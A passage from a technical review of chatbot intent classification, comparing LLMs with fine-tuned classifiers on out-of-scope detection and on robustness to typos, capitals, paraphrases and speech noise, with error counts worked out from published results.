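The Dialogflow and Rasa figures are for the platforms as they were in 2019, so they may not match the error rates of a bot built on either one today.

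### A small LLM against a fine-tuned classifier

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured the out-of-scope recall of three systems on the same 1,000 test sentences, so the results can be compared with BERT's. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM from Anthropic, received the list of intents and could answer "oos", but saw no example sentences (a *zero-shot* set-up). The other two were RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and a much simpler model that uses word and word-pair frequencies. Both were trained on the CLINC150 data, including 250 out-of-scope sentences.

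The LLM rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope sentences, RoBERTa 58.1% and the word-count model 36.4%. With 1,000 test sentences, chance could shift each figure by two or three points either way, which is too little to explain the gaps. RoBERTa's figure is almost the same as the 59.2% that BERT reached in 2019 with the same amount of out-of-scope training data. The LLM had no out-of-scope training data.

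The order changes on in-scope sentences, where RoBERTa got 96.0% right, the word-count model 90.7% and the LLM 89.2%. Rodrigues and Vas call these accuracies comparable, which understates the difference, since the LLM got 10.8% of the sentences wrong and RoBERTa 4.0%.

Their figures are enough to work out how many errors of each kind the systems made. The test has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope sentences, and the paper reports F1 as well as recall. Rearranging the F1 formula gives precision:

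precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

For the LLM, F1 is 0.850 and recall is 0.856, so precision is 0.850 × 0.856 / (1.712 − 0.850) = 0.844. Its 856 correct rejections therefore imply about 856 / 0.844 = 1,014 rejections in total, of which about 158 were in-scope sentences. The same calculation for RoBERTa, with an F1 of 0.730, gives about 11 false rejections. The LLM made 486 errors on in-scope sentences (10.8% of 4,500). Subtracting the 158 false rejections leaves about 328 wrong intents.

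| Errors on the CLINC150 test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (of 1,000) | 144 | 419 | 636 |
| False rejections (of 4,500) | 158 | 11 | 44 |
| Wrong intents (of 4,500) | 328 | 169 | 375 |

The LLM gets 630 of the 5,500 test sentences wrong and RoBERTa gets 599, which matches the accuracies of 88.5% and 89.1% that Rodrigues and Vas report. But the two systems make quite different kinds of errors, and their totals are close only because 18% of the test sentences are out of scope.

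### The same systems on different traffic

Suppose that a bot receives 10,000 sentences and only 5% of them are out of scope. If each system keeps its error rates, the counts become:

| Errors in 10,000 sentences, 5% out of scope | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (of 500) | 72 | 210 |
| False rejections (of 9,500) | 334 | 23 |
| Wrong intents (of 9,500) | 692 | 357 |

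If false acceptances and wrong intents both count as wrong actions, the LLM now takes 764 wrong actions and RoBERTa takes 567. RoBERTa also makes far fewer false rejections. It is therefore the better system here regardless of how wrong actions are weighted against false rejections, as long as the two kinds of wrong action are equally bad.

On the original test mix, RoBERTa took 588 wrong actions and the LLM 472, while the LLM made 147 more false rejections. The LLM is therefore better on that mix if a wrong action costs more than about 147 / 116 = 1.3 false rejections. Using the earlier example, in which a wrong action is five times as bad as a fallback, the LLM's errors cost 2,518 on the test mix and RoBERTa's 2,951. At 5% out-of-scope, they cost 4,154 and 2,858. (These sums leave out the fallbacks that out-of-scope sentences deserve.)

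The two systems take equally many wrong actions when the out-of-scope share s satisfies

0.144 × s + 0.073 × (1 − s) = 0.419 × s + 0.038 × (1 − s)

which gives s of about 11%. Below that share, RoBERTa has fewer errors of both sorts. Above it, the LLM takes fewer wrong actions but still sends more valid requests to fallback, and the choice depends on what each error costs.

The answer changes again if wrong intents do little harm, for instance because the bot confirms every request and users can easily correct it, but false acceptances do serious harm. With 5% out-of-scope traffic, the LLM makes 138 fewer false acceptances but 311 more false rejections, so it would then be worth using if a false acceptance were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection.

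These comparisons test each system at only one setting. RoBERTa rejected only 11 of 4,500 in-scope sentences, so a developer could add a threshold and catch more out-of-scope sentences before false rejections became a nuisance. Rodrigues and Vas did not test a threshold. They also did not try a larger LLM or example sentences in the prompt, either of which might have led the LLM to choose fewer wrong intents.

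RoBERTa was also much faster, taking a median of 2.4 milliseconds per sentence compared with 981 for the LLM, which cost about $0.25 per thousand sentences. But a fine-tuned classifier can only choose from the intents it was trained on. When Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first, it scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second. The LLM, given only the relevant list of intents, scored about 94% on both. For a bot whose scope changes often, this flexibility may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Rodrigues and Vas also found the LLM more robust to speech-recognition errors.

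### Held-out intents

Collecting out-of-scope sentences takes a lot of work, so many researchers create them from an ordinary dataset by hiding some intents from the classifier and treating the sentences for those intents as out of scope. In Banking77, all 77 intents concern one bank's customers, so every sentence held out this way is near out-of-scope. Shaheen and Mendelson used such held-out classes for their near out-of-scope tests.

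*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of LLMs on this test. It compared ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with three smaller models trained on the known intents. With half of Banking77's intents known, ChatGPT rejected 22% of the out-of-scope sentences, while the trained models rejected between 67% and 85%. On CLINC150, where held-out intents are often further from the known ones, ChatGPT rejected 37%.

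ChatGPT became much worse at rejecting out-of-scope sentences as the list of known intents grew. Wang and colleagues kept the number of out-of-scope intents at 20 and increased the number of known ones from 5 to 40, with five example sentences for each in the prompt. ChatGPT's rate of correct rejection fell from 89% to 33%, while that of the best-trained competing model fell only from 91% to 77%. When they gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents and the dataset's original out-of-scope sentences, it also answered about 8.5% of the test sentences with an intent that was not on the list. A bot has no action for such an intent, so its developer must decide how to handle these answers.

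Sali and Toraman repeated the half-and-half split a year later with GPT-4o, on three public datasets and three they had collected from deployed applications. Their baseline was a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, and they sent a sentence to fallback when the classifier's confidence was below 0.9. They compared this baseline with GPT-4o choosing from a list, and with their hybrid of the two.

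They wrote three prompts for the hybrid. The balanced prompt only asks GPT-4o whether the sentence fits the intent that the small classifier guessed. The sceptical prompt tells it to look for subtle differences. The contrastive prompt also includes examples from the classifier's second and third choices, to show what the intent does not cover.

| System | Banking77: out-of-scope recall | Banking77: in-scope F1 | Banking77: overall F1 | CLINC150: out-of-scope recall | CLINC150: in-scope F1 | CLINC150: overall F1 |
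|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, 0.9 threshold | 42.5 | 92.7 | 76.7 | 56.0 | 95.9 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 88.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, up to 45 examples per intent | 53.9 | 90.7 | 78.4 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7 | 93.0 | 83.2 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 70.7 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
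| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 99.4 | 90.5 | 91.4 |

On Banking77, the sceptical hybrid raised out-of-scope recall from the small classifier's 42.5% to 84.0%, while in-scope F1 fell from 92.7 to 89.7. About 385 of the 770 test sentences were out of scope, so the small classifier wrongly accepted roughly 221 of them as in scope and the sceptical hybrid roughly 62.

The in-scope F1 seems to be calculated on in-scope sentences alone. If it counted false acceptances against the intents that received them, the small classifier could not have scored 92.7 while accepting more than half of the out-of-scope sentences. The overall F1 counts false acceptances, and it rises from 76.7 to 86.3.

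The best prompt depends on the dataset. The sceptical prompt did best on Banking77, but on CLINC150 it gained less than 3 points of recall over the balanced prompt and lost more than 5 points of in-scope F1. The balanced prompt already led to the rejection of nearly all out-of-scope sentences there, so the sceptical prompt mostly added rejections of valid requests.

The small classifier was also a weak baseline. Sali and Toraman used the same threshold of 0.9 everywhere, and it rejected only 42.5% of out-of-scope sentences, well below the 67% to 85% that trained models in the earlier study rejected on the same dataset. One of those models rejected 85% while classifying 85% of in-scope sentences correctly. The splits and in-scope measures differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the hybrid probably beats a purpose-built detector by much less than it beats a plain threshold.

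The results were different on data from deployed applications in banking, insurance and telecoms, where the small classifier had high recall, between 82% and 86%, but an in-scope F1 of only 66 to 75. Its training sets averaged just 5 to 10 sentences per intent, so it may rarely have reached a confidence of 0.9, in which case it would have rejected in-scope and out-of-scope sentences alike. The contrastive hybrid had the highest out-of-scope F1 on all three datasets, at about 88, though GPT-4o with examples in its prompt was better on in-scope banking and insurance sentences.

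Longer intent lists still hurt GPT-4o, though less than they had hurt GPT-3.5. Sali and Toraman held out a quarter of CLINC150's intents and varied the number of known ones. When GPT-4o chose from the whole list with examples, going from 37 to 112 intents lowered its recall from 91% to 78%. The balanced hybrid's recall fell from 98% to 95%, since GPT-4o considers only one intent however long the list is. Checking a single intent also closed most of the gap between models. Given only the intent names, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had about 55% recall on CLINC150, and GPT-4o had 81%. As checkers in the balanced hybrid, all three reached at least 95%.

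### Different systems miss different sentences

A hybrid is most useful if its parts fail on different sentences. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) examined this with four open-weight LLMs, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and three older classifiers designed to learn from a few examples. It ran them on CLINC150, Banking77 and a third set of assistant requests, with up to 60% of the intents held out, then compared the majority vote of the LLMs with that of the older classifiers.

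On out-of-scope sentences, both groups were wrong 39.4% of the time and exactly one was wrong 41.2% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.14 on out-of-scope sentences and 0.50 on in-scope sentences, where 1 means that they fail on the same sentences.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how well the two groups could do in combination. The LLMs rejected 42.0% of the out-of-scope sentences and the older classifiers 38.0%. A bot that fell back whenever either group rejected a sentence would have rejected 60.6%. It would also have rejected more of the valid requests, but at most 15.4%, the share of in-scope sentences on which at least one group made any kind of error. Grote and colleagues did not test this rule, which would still have accepted about four in ten out-of-scope sentences.

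The LLMs could probably have done better with a different prompt. For this comparison, Grote and colleagues listed "unknown" alongside the intents and told the LLMs to choose it if unsure. In a separate experiment, they asked the LLMs directly whether the sentence was an outlier among the examples. This gave higher recall and lower precision, much as the sceptical prompt did for GPT-4o.

The results in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) seem at first to contradict the finding that LLMs are better at rejecting out-of-scope sentences. The paper uses two datasets of conversations between three or more people, one from television shows and the other from visitors talking to a receptionist robot in a hospital. The researchers fine-tuned BERT five times on ten examples per intent and rejected a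 sentence when the five models' predictions differed too much. On the television data, BERT had an out-of-scope F1 of 49, and the three open LLMs scored between 12 and 39. On the hospital data, BERT scored 41, and the best LLM, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 36.

But BERT got only 10.5% of the in-scope television sentences right. It got its F1 score by rejecting most of the sentences. The hospital counts can be reconstructed from the percentages, which fit a test of 160 sentences, 27 of them out of scope. BERT rejected 23 of the 27 out-of-scope sentences, but also about 63 of the 133 in-scope ones. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 7 of the out-of-scope sentences and 5 of the in-scope ones. A hospital would hardly want a chatbot that rejects nearly half of the requests it could handle. With only 27 out-of-scope sentences, neither model's recall figure is precise.

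The researchers also used BERT to shorten the list of intents given to the LLM, keeping the most probable ones. On the hospital data, this raised the out-of-scope F1 of all three LLMs when they were combined with BERT. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, rose from 33 to 45. On the television data, the shorter list made little difference to DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3.

### Limits of crowdsourced sentences and held-out intents

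Researchers disagree about whether collected out-of-scope sentences or held-out intents make the fairer test. Larson and colleagues objected to held-out classes in 2019 because these form a few coherent groups, whereas real users ask for all sorts of things. Grote and colleagues discarded CLINC150's own out-of-scope sentences because they follow a different distribution from the rest, and because holding out intents gave the researchers more control. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier studies that used LLMs to group sentences by intent also discarded those sentences. A recall figure for CLINC150 can therefore refer to the 1,000 collected sentences or to any number of held-out splits, and the figures are not interchangeable.

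Held-out intents also include only requests that a dataset's designers foresaw, named and illustrated with dozens of examples. They leave out the requests nobody foresaw, which are the ones a deployed bot most needs to catch.

Some held-out intents may also be so similar to a known one that people would disagree about the label. Suppose a tester keeps an intent for customers asking when a new card will arrive and holds out the one for customers whose card is late. "Where's my card?" could belong to either, but the test will count one of the two answers as an error. Sali and Toraman suspect that mislabelled and overlapping examples partly explain the lower scores on Banking77.

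Crowd workers write what they imagine they would say. Those who wrote the sentences in CLINC150 had not lost a card or missed a payment, and they were not replying to something the bot had just said. The researchers also converted all the text to lower case and removed the punctuation at the end. The test contains the same number of sentences for every intent, while a real bank gets far more questions about balances than about most other things. Most importantly, researchers choose the share of out-of-scope sentences, which is 18% in CLINC150 and about half in the split that Sali and Toraman used. The result of comparing the LLM with RoBERTa depended on that share. Developers have to estimate it from their own logs because it cannot be learned from such benchmarks.

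One problem applies only to LLMs. CLINC150 and Banking77 have been public for years, and Grote and colleagues warn that LLMs may have trained on them. An LLM that has memorized the full list of Banking77 intents could have an unfair advantage when researchers withhold half of the intents.

### Frontier models

GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their error rates are probably out of date. Two 2026 benchmarks that include sentences from CLINC150 and Banking77 test much stronger models, but their results look contradictory.

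*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) turned 49 datasets into multiple-choice questions. In May 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 60% on the main set of 12,909 questions, compared with an estimated 81% for people. On a harder set of 470 questions, they scored 11.7%, 21.5% and 16.6% respectively, compared with 15.2% for random guessing.

These low scores are weak evidence about task chatbots. Besides requests to assistants, the questions cover the purpose of citations in scientific papers, propaganda in news articles and the aims of abusive posts. The researchers built the harder set from questions that every open model had got wrong on its first run, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection. Each question also has at most ten options, which always include the right answer, so a model never has to reject a sentence. Yin and colleagues found no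 clear tendency for the commercial models to do better on older datasets, which would have been a sign of memorisation.

In November, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) published results for newer models in *SO-Arena*. Their easy intent questions consist of 42 requests from CLINC150, 40 from Banking77 and 18 from another dataset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got all 100 right and GPT-6 Luna got 99. Several open models with around 30 billion parameters scored between 97 and 100, so the questions no longer separate good models from one another. GPT-6 Sol dropped to 78 when it had to find a customer's two goals in a complete service conversation.

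A model can score perfectly on those 100 questions and still accept some out-of-scope requests. Some of the questions offer four intents to choose from, and the rest ask whether one given intent applies. Both tasks are easier than picking from a list of 77 or 150 intents. Only 11 of the requests are out of scope, and a model that wrongly accepted 24% of such requests would still get all 11 right about one time in twenty.

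Li, Dong and colleagues also tested rejection more directly, on 18 models that choose from a list of options in a single fast step, without writing out any reasoning. A chatbot developer might well use such a model as an intent classifier. The researchers showed each question twice, once unchanged and once with the right option removed, and had each model estimate the probability that the right option was missing. A score of 0 meant the estimates were no better than chance, and a score of 1 meant the model always gave the higher probability to the version without the right option.

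The scores ranged from near 0 to about 0.8 and followed general accuracy only loosely. Kev-27B, Jev API 1.14 and JevAny-27B each detected missing answers better than the four models with the highest accuracy scores. The questions came from many fields besides intent classification. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-6.

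## Experiments with malformed and reworded sentences

Out-of-scope benchmarks measure how often a classifier accepts sentences it should reject. A classifier can also fail on valid requests that are misspelled or worded in unexpected ways. To measure this, researchers take sentences with known intents, corrupt or reword them without changing the intent, and give the classifier both versions. Any drop in accuracy then comes from the change in form. For example, if a banking chatbot classifies 96 of 100 requests correctly, but only 90 after typos are added to them, the typos have lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points.

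### Seven changes to one sentence

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) tested seven kinds of change that are common in messages to deployed chatbots. It used two older datasets, ATIS, which contains questions about air travel, and SNIPS, which has seven intents for a voice assistant, such as playing music. The classifier was BERT, fine-tuned on the original training sentences to predict the intent and the slots together. The table shows what each change does to one sentence and how often BERT then chose the right intent, averaged over three training runs.

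| Change | Example | ATIS accuracy | SNIPS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | book a flight from San Jose to NYC | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Abbreviation | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC | 85.5% | 97.6% |
| All capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC | 72.2% | 23.3% |
| Misspelling | book a flite from San Jose to NYC | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Different word form | start booking a flight from San Jose to NYC | 97.4% | 98.0% |
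| Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC | 77.8% | 98.5% |
| Added punctuation | book a flight from San Jose to NYC. | 98.9% | not tested |
| Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC | 76.8% | 98.5% |

Trained staff wrote the changed sentences for every kind of change except capitals and misspellings. They altered only the words around the slot values, so cities and dates stayed as they were, and they skipped sentences they couldn't change naturally. This left between 99 and 243 ATIS sentences for each handwritten change. One program capitalised all 893 ATIS test sentences, and another replaced 15% of the words with real misspellings from a public collection.

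Capital letters lowered accuracy the most. The researchers used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from lower case. Its vocabulary lacks most fully capitalised words, so it splits "WOULD" into the fragments "W", "O", "U" and "LD", which the classifier had not learned to connect with any intent. BERT scored 72.2% on ATIS, but about 71% of the test sentences belong to a single intent, flight, so a program that always answered "flight" would do almost as well. On SNIPS, BERT scored 23.3%, not far above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven intents. A developer can avoid the problem by converting every sentence to lower case, both in training and in use.

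The losses on synonyms and paraphrases come from narrow training data. BERT had learned from ATIS that "flight" signals the flight intent and "plane" the aircraft intent, so when a sentence used "planes" to mean flights, it chose aircraft. Apart from the slot values, ATIS sentences use only about 430 different words, roughly half as many as SNIPS sentences. On SNIPS, the same changes did not measurably hurt BERT's performance. A bot whose developer wrote five or ten similar examples per intent is probably closer to ATIS. Each of these ATIS tests had a little over 200 sentences, so chance could shift the figures by 5 or 6 points, far less than the drops of about 20.

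Misspellings hardly affected the choice of intent, but they lowered the F1 for finding slot values from 95.6 to 86.5 on ATIS and from 96.3 to 91.2 on SNIPS. BERT could recognise a request for a flight but miss that "nite" was the time of day, so a bot would have to ask for a time the user had already given.

### Typos and newer models

Typos did more harm to LLMs that had no training on the intents. Ganesh and colleagues gave each of 41 open-weight models a list of 60 intents and 500 requests from MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests. They then repeated the test with four changes: random typos, lower case, no punctuation, and neighbouring words swapped. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the original requests right, swapping words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. Typos did the most damage, and their effect varied widely.

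| Model | Original requests | Loss from typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate of all 41 models on the original requests, 9.4 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Typos erased that lead, so a developer who compared the two on clean text alone would expect an advantage that disappears when users misspell words. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, with a single random seed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss amounts to six or seven sentences out of 500, so a second set of typos could easily give a different figure, but chance cannot explain the loss of 25.9 points.

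The kind of typos used may partly explain why BERT coped so much better than the LLMs. Human misspellings such as "flite" usually keep the sound of the word, but random insertions, deletions and substitutions of letters may not. BERT had also trained on thousands of ATIS sentences, while the LLMs had only a list of intent names.

All 28 models lost exactly 0.0 points when the sentences were lowercased, and Ganesh and colleagues concluded that lowercasing is not a problem for LLMs. But Brom and Weigang (2026), who used the same dataset in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describe its text as already in lower case. The models had therefore almost certainly received identical sentences twice, so the result provides no evidence about capitals. Capitals can still matter to recent models. *TypedBench* (2026) changed the surface form of 200 support tickets in six ways, and capitals caused the largest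 loss for all three models tested. Jev, a commercial model, lost 6 points when judging a ticket's priority. Two versions of Laya, an open-weight model, lost 27.5 and 30.5 points when choosing the queue for a ticket.

Jev and Laya both choose from a list of options in a single step. Brom and Weigang tested them on 1,000 MASSIVE requests in English and the same number in Portuguese. They put typos in 10% of the words, and in the heaviest condition put typos in 20%, swapped words and removed punctuation as well. The English results were:

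| Model | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Heaviest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Laya, fine-tuned on the intents | 97.3% | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| Laya, not fine-tuned | 81.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The fine-tuned Laya beat Jev by 1.2 points on clean English text but trailed it by 2.7 under the heaviest noise, so the ranking again depended on how noisy the text was. Jev's small losses suggest that typos need not do much harm to a good model, at least when they are random.

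Typos chosen to mislead the model are far more damaging. Brom and Weigang also searched for the single typo that most lowered the probability of the model's original answer, applied it, and repeated the search. One such typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer for 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, two changed it for 59%, and three for 77.5%. These figures describe the worst case, since customers don't choose their typos to confuse a classifier. High initial confidence gave little protection, as half of the answers that changed had started with a probability of about 0.9999 or higher.

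### Training on noised sentences

The usual remedy is *data augmentation*, in which the developer adds altered copies of the training sentences, labelled with the same intents. Sengupta and colleagues generated these copies with a program because handwritten ones are expensive. They made typos based on common keyboard slips, took synonyms from a dictionary and kept those that read most naturally, and made paraphrases by translating sentences into Chinese and back. They tested on the same sentences as before. If they had tested on the program's own alterations, a classifier might have done well just by learning the program's patterns.

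The table shows how often BERT chose the right intent on three of the changed ATIS sets after different kinds of training.

| Added to the training data | Unchanged sentences | All capitals | Paraphrases | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| Capitals | 97.2% | 98.2% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| Paraphrases | 97.3% | 70.8% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
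| A tuned mix of all kinds | 97.5% | 98.3% | 91.4% | 91.7% |

Training on one kind of change often helped with another, which Sengupta and colleagues call *cross-noise robustness transfer*. Adding paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy on synonyms by 15 points, slightly more than adding synonyms did. Capitals were an exception, since the classifier handled them well only when its training data included them. The tuned mix recovered most of the lost accuracy across all kinds of change and lowered accuracy on unchanged sentences by 0.4 points. On SNIPS it raised accuracy on capitals from 23.3% to 98.6%.

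The gains on misspelled slot values were also large. Adding artificial typos to the ATIS training data raised the slot F1 on real misspellings from 86.5 to 94.6, so the artificial typos were similar enough to real ones to help. Sengupta and colleagues also tried adding typos earlier, while BERT was still learning general English from books and Wikipedia, but this raised the slot F1 by less than one point on each dataset.

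Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, found less transfer. Their toolkit, LAUG, alters sentences in four ways: it edits words (by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing them), paraphrases sentences, simulates speech recognition, and adds the hesitations and corrections of ordinary speech, as in "I want to um go to uh Cambridge". The researchers trained BERT on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about subjects such as trains, restaurants and tourist attractions. They scored it with an F1 that counts slot values as well as intents, so a misheard city is an error even if the bot correctly identifies the request for a train.

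| BERT's F1 on MultiWOZ | Unchanged | Word changes | Paraphrases | Simulated speech recognition | Hesitations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 93.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| With altered copies of all four kinds | 93.3 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.7 |

When Liu and colleagues left simulated speech out of the added copies, BERT's score on that test fell from 89.9 to 83.5, close to its original score. Leaving out hesitations and corrections had a similar effect. Synonyms and paraphrases both replace familiar words, which may be why training on one helped with the other in the ATIS test. An "um", a misheard word and a capitalised sentence have much less in common, so a developer needs training examples of each broad kind of malformed sentence that the bot's users produce.

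Self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" caused most of the harm from spoken hesitations. Without them, BERT would have lost 2.4 points on that test instead of 7.4. A classifier trained on text without such corrections would not learn to ignore the first city.

Training on noise also helped the newer Laya. When Brom and Weigang altered half of its training sentences at random, its accuracy on noisy text rose by 0.8 points in English and 1.6 in Portuguese, with no loss on clean text. The Portuguese gain recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

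### Speech

Rodrigues and Vas tested how background noise affects speech recognition. They had a commercial text-to-speech voice read out 120 CLINC150 sentences, added white noise at four levels, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They gave the transcripts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and to the word-count model. Noise levels are given as the strength of the voice relative to the noise, in decibels. At 20 dB the voice has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

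| Recording | Claude Haiku 4.5: right answers out of 120 | Word-count model: right answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 118 | 111 |
| 20 dB | 118 | 112 |
| 10 dB | 117 | 109 |
| 5 dB | 115 | 106 |
| 0 dB | 111 | 96 |

At 0 dB, Whisper's word error rate was about 29%, but the LLM got 92.5% of the sentences right, 7 sentences fewer than without noise. The word-count model got 80.0% right, 15 sentences fewer than without noise. A model that counts words treats a misheard word as a different word, whereas an LLM can often work out the request from the rest of the sentence.

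The experiment did not include RoBERTa, so it does not show that an LLM withstands noise better than the kind of fine-tuned classifier many bots use. RoBERTa reads words in context and would probably lose less accuracy than the word-count model. The 120 sentences were also easier than most. The LLM got 98.3% of them right without noise, compared with 89.2% of all in-scope sentences in the CLINC150 test. The experiment also used a single clear synthetic voice, while real callers' voices vary.

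Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, transcribed 2,974 recordings of real people with a larger version of Whisper. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google LLM, choose one of 77 intents for each transcript. They then degraded the recordings and counted how often the chosen intent changed. Background noise at 10 dB changed it for 13.5% of recordings. The noise turned 6.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 4 percentage points in accuracy.

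Suppressing the noise made the results worse. After recordings were processed with MetricGAN+, a noise-suppression program designed to make speech sound better, the chosen intent differed from the original for 31.8% of them, and the net loss was about 16 points. The program had removed parts of the speech that Whisper needed. "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go", which Gemini assigned to an intent for miscellaneous remarks. A spelling checker cannot correct such an error, because every word in the transcript is a real word. Echo from a loudspeaker was even worse, changing 83.6% of the choices, because Whisper often transcribed the voice from the loudspeaker instead of the user's.

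### From typos to fallback

Most of these experiments measure whether the classifier picks the right intent when it cannot reject the sentence. A deployed bot can, so the lost accuracy could turn into wrong actions or needless requests to rephrase. The distance score tested by Li and colleagues rejected practically every banking question that an LLM had reworded, which is direct evidence of false rejections. The evidence for typos is less direct.

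Brom and Weigang's results show that some malformed requests still pass a threshold with the wrong intent. They used clean requests to choose the threshold, aiming for at least 95% of accepted answers to be right, and repeated this with 1,000 random samples. On clean test requests, the thresholds for Jev and the fine-tuned Laya always met the target. On English requests with typos in 10% of the words and the other changes, Laya's thresholds missed it 97% of the time and Jev's 75% of the time.

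Worst-case typos can make a bot reject a valid request or act on the wrong intent. The fine-tuned Laya classified "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993. When Brom and Weigang changed it to "open temprature", the top intent became playing music, at 0.33. A bot with a threshold of 0.7 would ask the user to rephrase, which is a false rejection. When the Portuguese request "eliminar uma lista" (delete a list) became "eiminar uma lisha", Laya chose an intent for brightening the lights, at 0.90, and the same bot would act on it.

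Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, included out-of-scope sentences in a noise test. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on CLINC150 and Banking77, using either the original sentences or copies to which they had added greetings, background, follow-up questions and a few mild typos. For example, "What can you do to unblock my pin?" might gain the opening "I'm receiving an error message". They trained each version of the model ten times with different random seeds.

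The padding did little harm, though the loss depended on how the model combined its word representations into one for the whole sentence. On Banking77, F1 fell by 2.2 points with a simple average, because the greeting counted as much as "unblock" and "pin". It fell by only 0.4 with a method that learned which words to weight more heavily. On CLINC150, the F1 of the five main versions moved by less than a point in either direction. But this F1 covers in-scope and out-of-scope sentences together, so gains elsewhere could hide a rise in false rejections. The model had also trained on padded sentences, unlike a bot trained only on a developer's tidy examples.

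*TypedBench* tested changes in form and out-of-scope rejection separately, on the same kind of ticket. For 54 tickets, it removed the right option and offered "none of the above". Jev chose it 56% of the time, and the two versions of Laya chose it 76% and 100% of the time. These figures do not show whether writing an in-scope ticket in capitals makes a model more likely to choose "none of the above". *RADDLE* (2020), an older checklist for task chatbots, also tests reworded sentences, speech errors and out-of-domain sentences separately.

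To measure false rejections from typos, a tester would send a bot the same in-scope sentences with and without misspellings, keep the threshold unchanged, and compare the number of fallbacks. Repeating the test with out-of-scope sentences would show whether typos also cause the bot to accept some that it would otherwise reject.

Logs from a live bot cannot easily replace this test. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* (2019) counts requests as out-of-domain when the assistant could not possibly fulfil them, such as booking a hotel on Mars, but also when the intent is unclear, probably because of speech-recognition errors. One example is "Can you forget that private with 10%". The user may have asked for something the assistant could do, but rejecting the sentence would still look correct in the statistics. Fela and Mowlaee found a similar pattern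 in answers that changed from right to wrong after noise suppression. Nearly half of them were assigned to the intents for greetings or miscellaneous remarks. If Gemini had had a fallback option, many of those requests would probably have gone there.

### Artificial and real noise

Liu and colleagues checked their artificial alterations against real speech. They took 120 combinations of intents and slot values from the MultiWOZ test set and had people express each one aloud in two ways, in their own words. A speech recogniser transcribed the 240 recordings. BERT's F1 on these transcripts was 65.2, compared with an average of 87.0 on the four artificial tests and 93.4 on the original sentences. Training on altered copies raised the score on real speech to 69.1, still far below the artificial tests.

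Testing one alteration at a time badly underestimated the difficulty of real speech. Liu and colleagues examined BERT's errors by hand and found that a quarter involved several problems at once, such as an unusual phrase that the recogniser had also misheard. Varied wording contributed to 44% of the errors. The sample of 240 recordings is small, and the recogniser predates Whisper, so the loss would probably be smaller today.

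Artificial noise can also exaggerate the problem. Programs that swap in synonyms or similar-sounding words sometimes produce sentences that few people would write. Examples in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) include "email to novel contact" for "email to new contact", and "wynn is the event going to start". A classifier that fails on these may still work well for real customers. In Sengupta and colleagues' test, people wrote the synonyms and other people checked a sample, so the 20-point loss on ATIS is more credible than a similar loss on machine-made synonyms would be.

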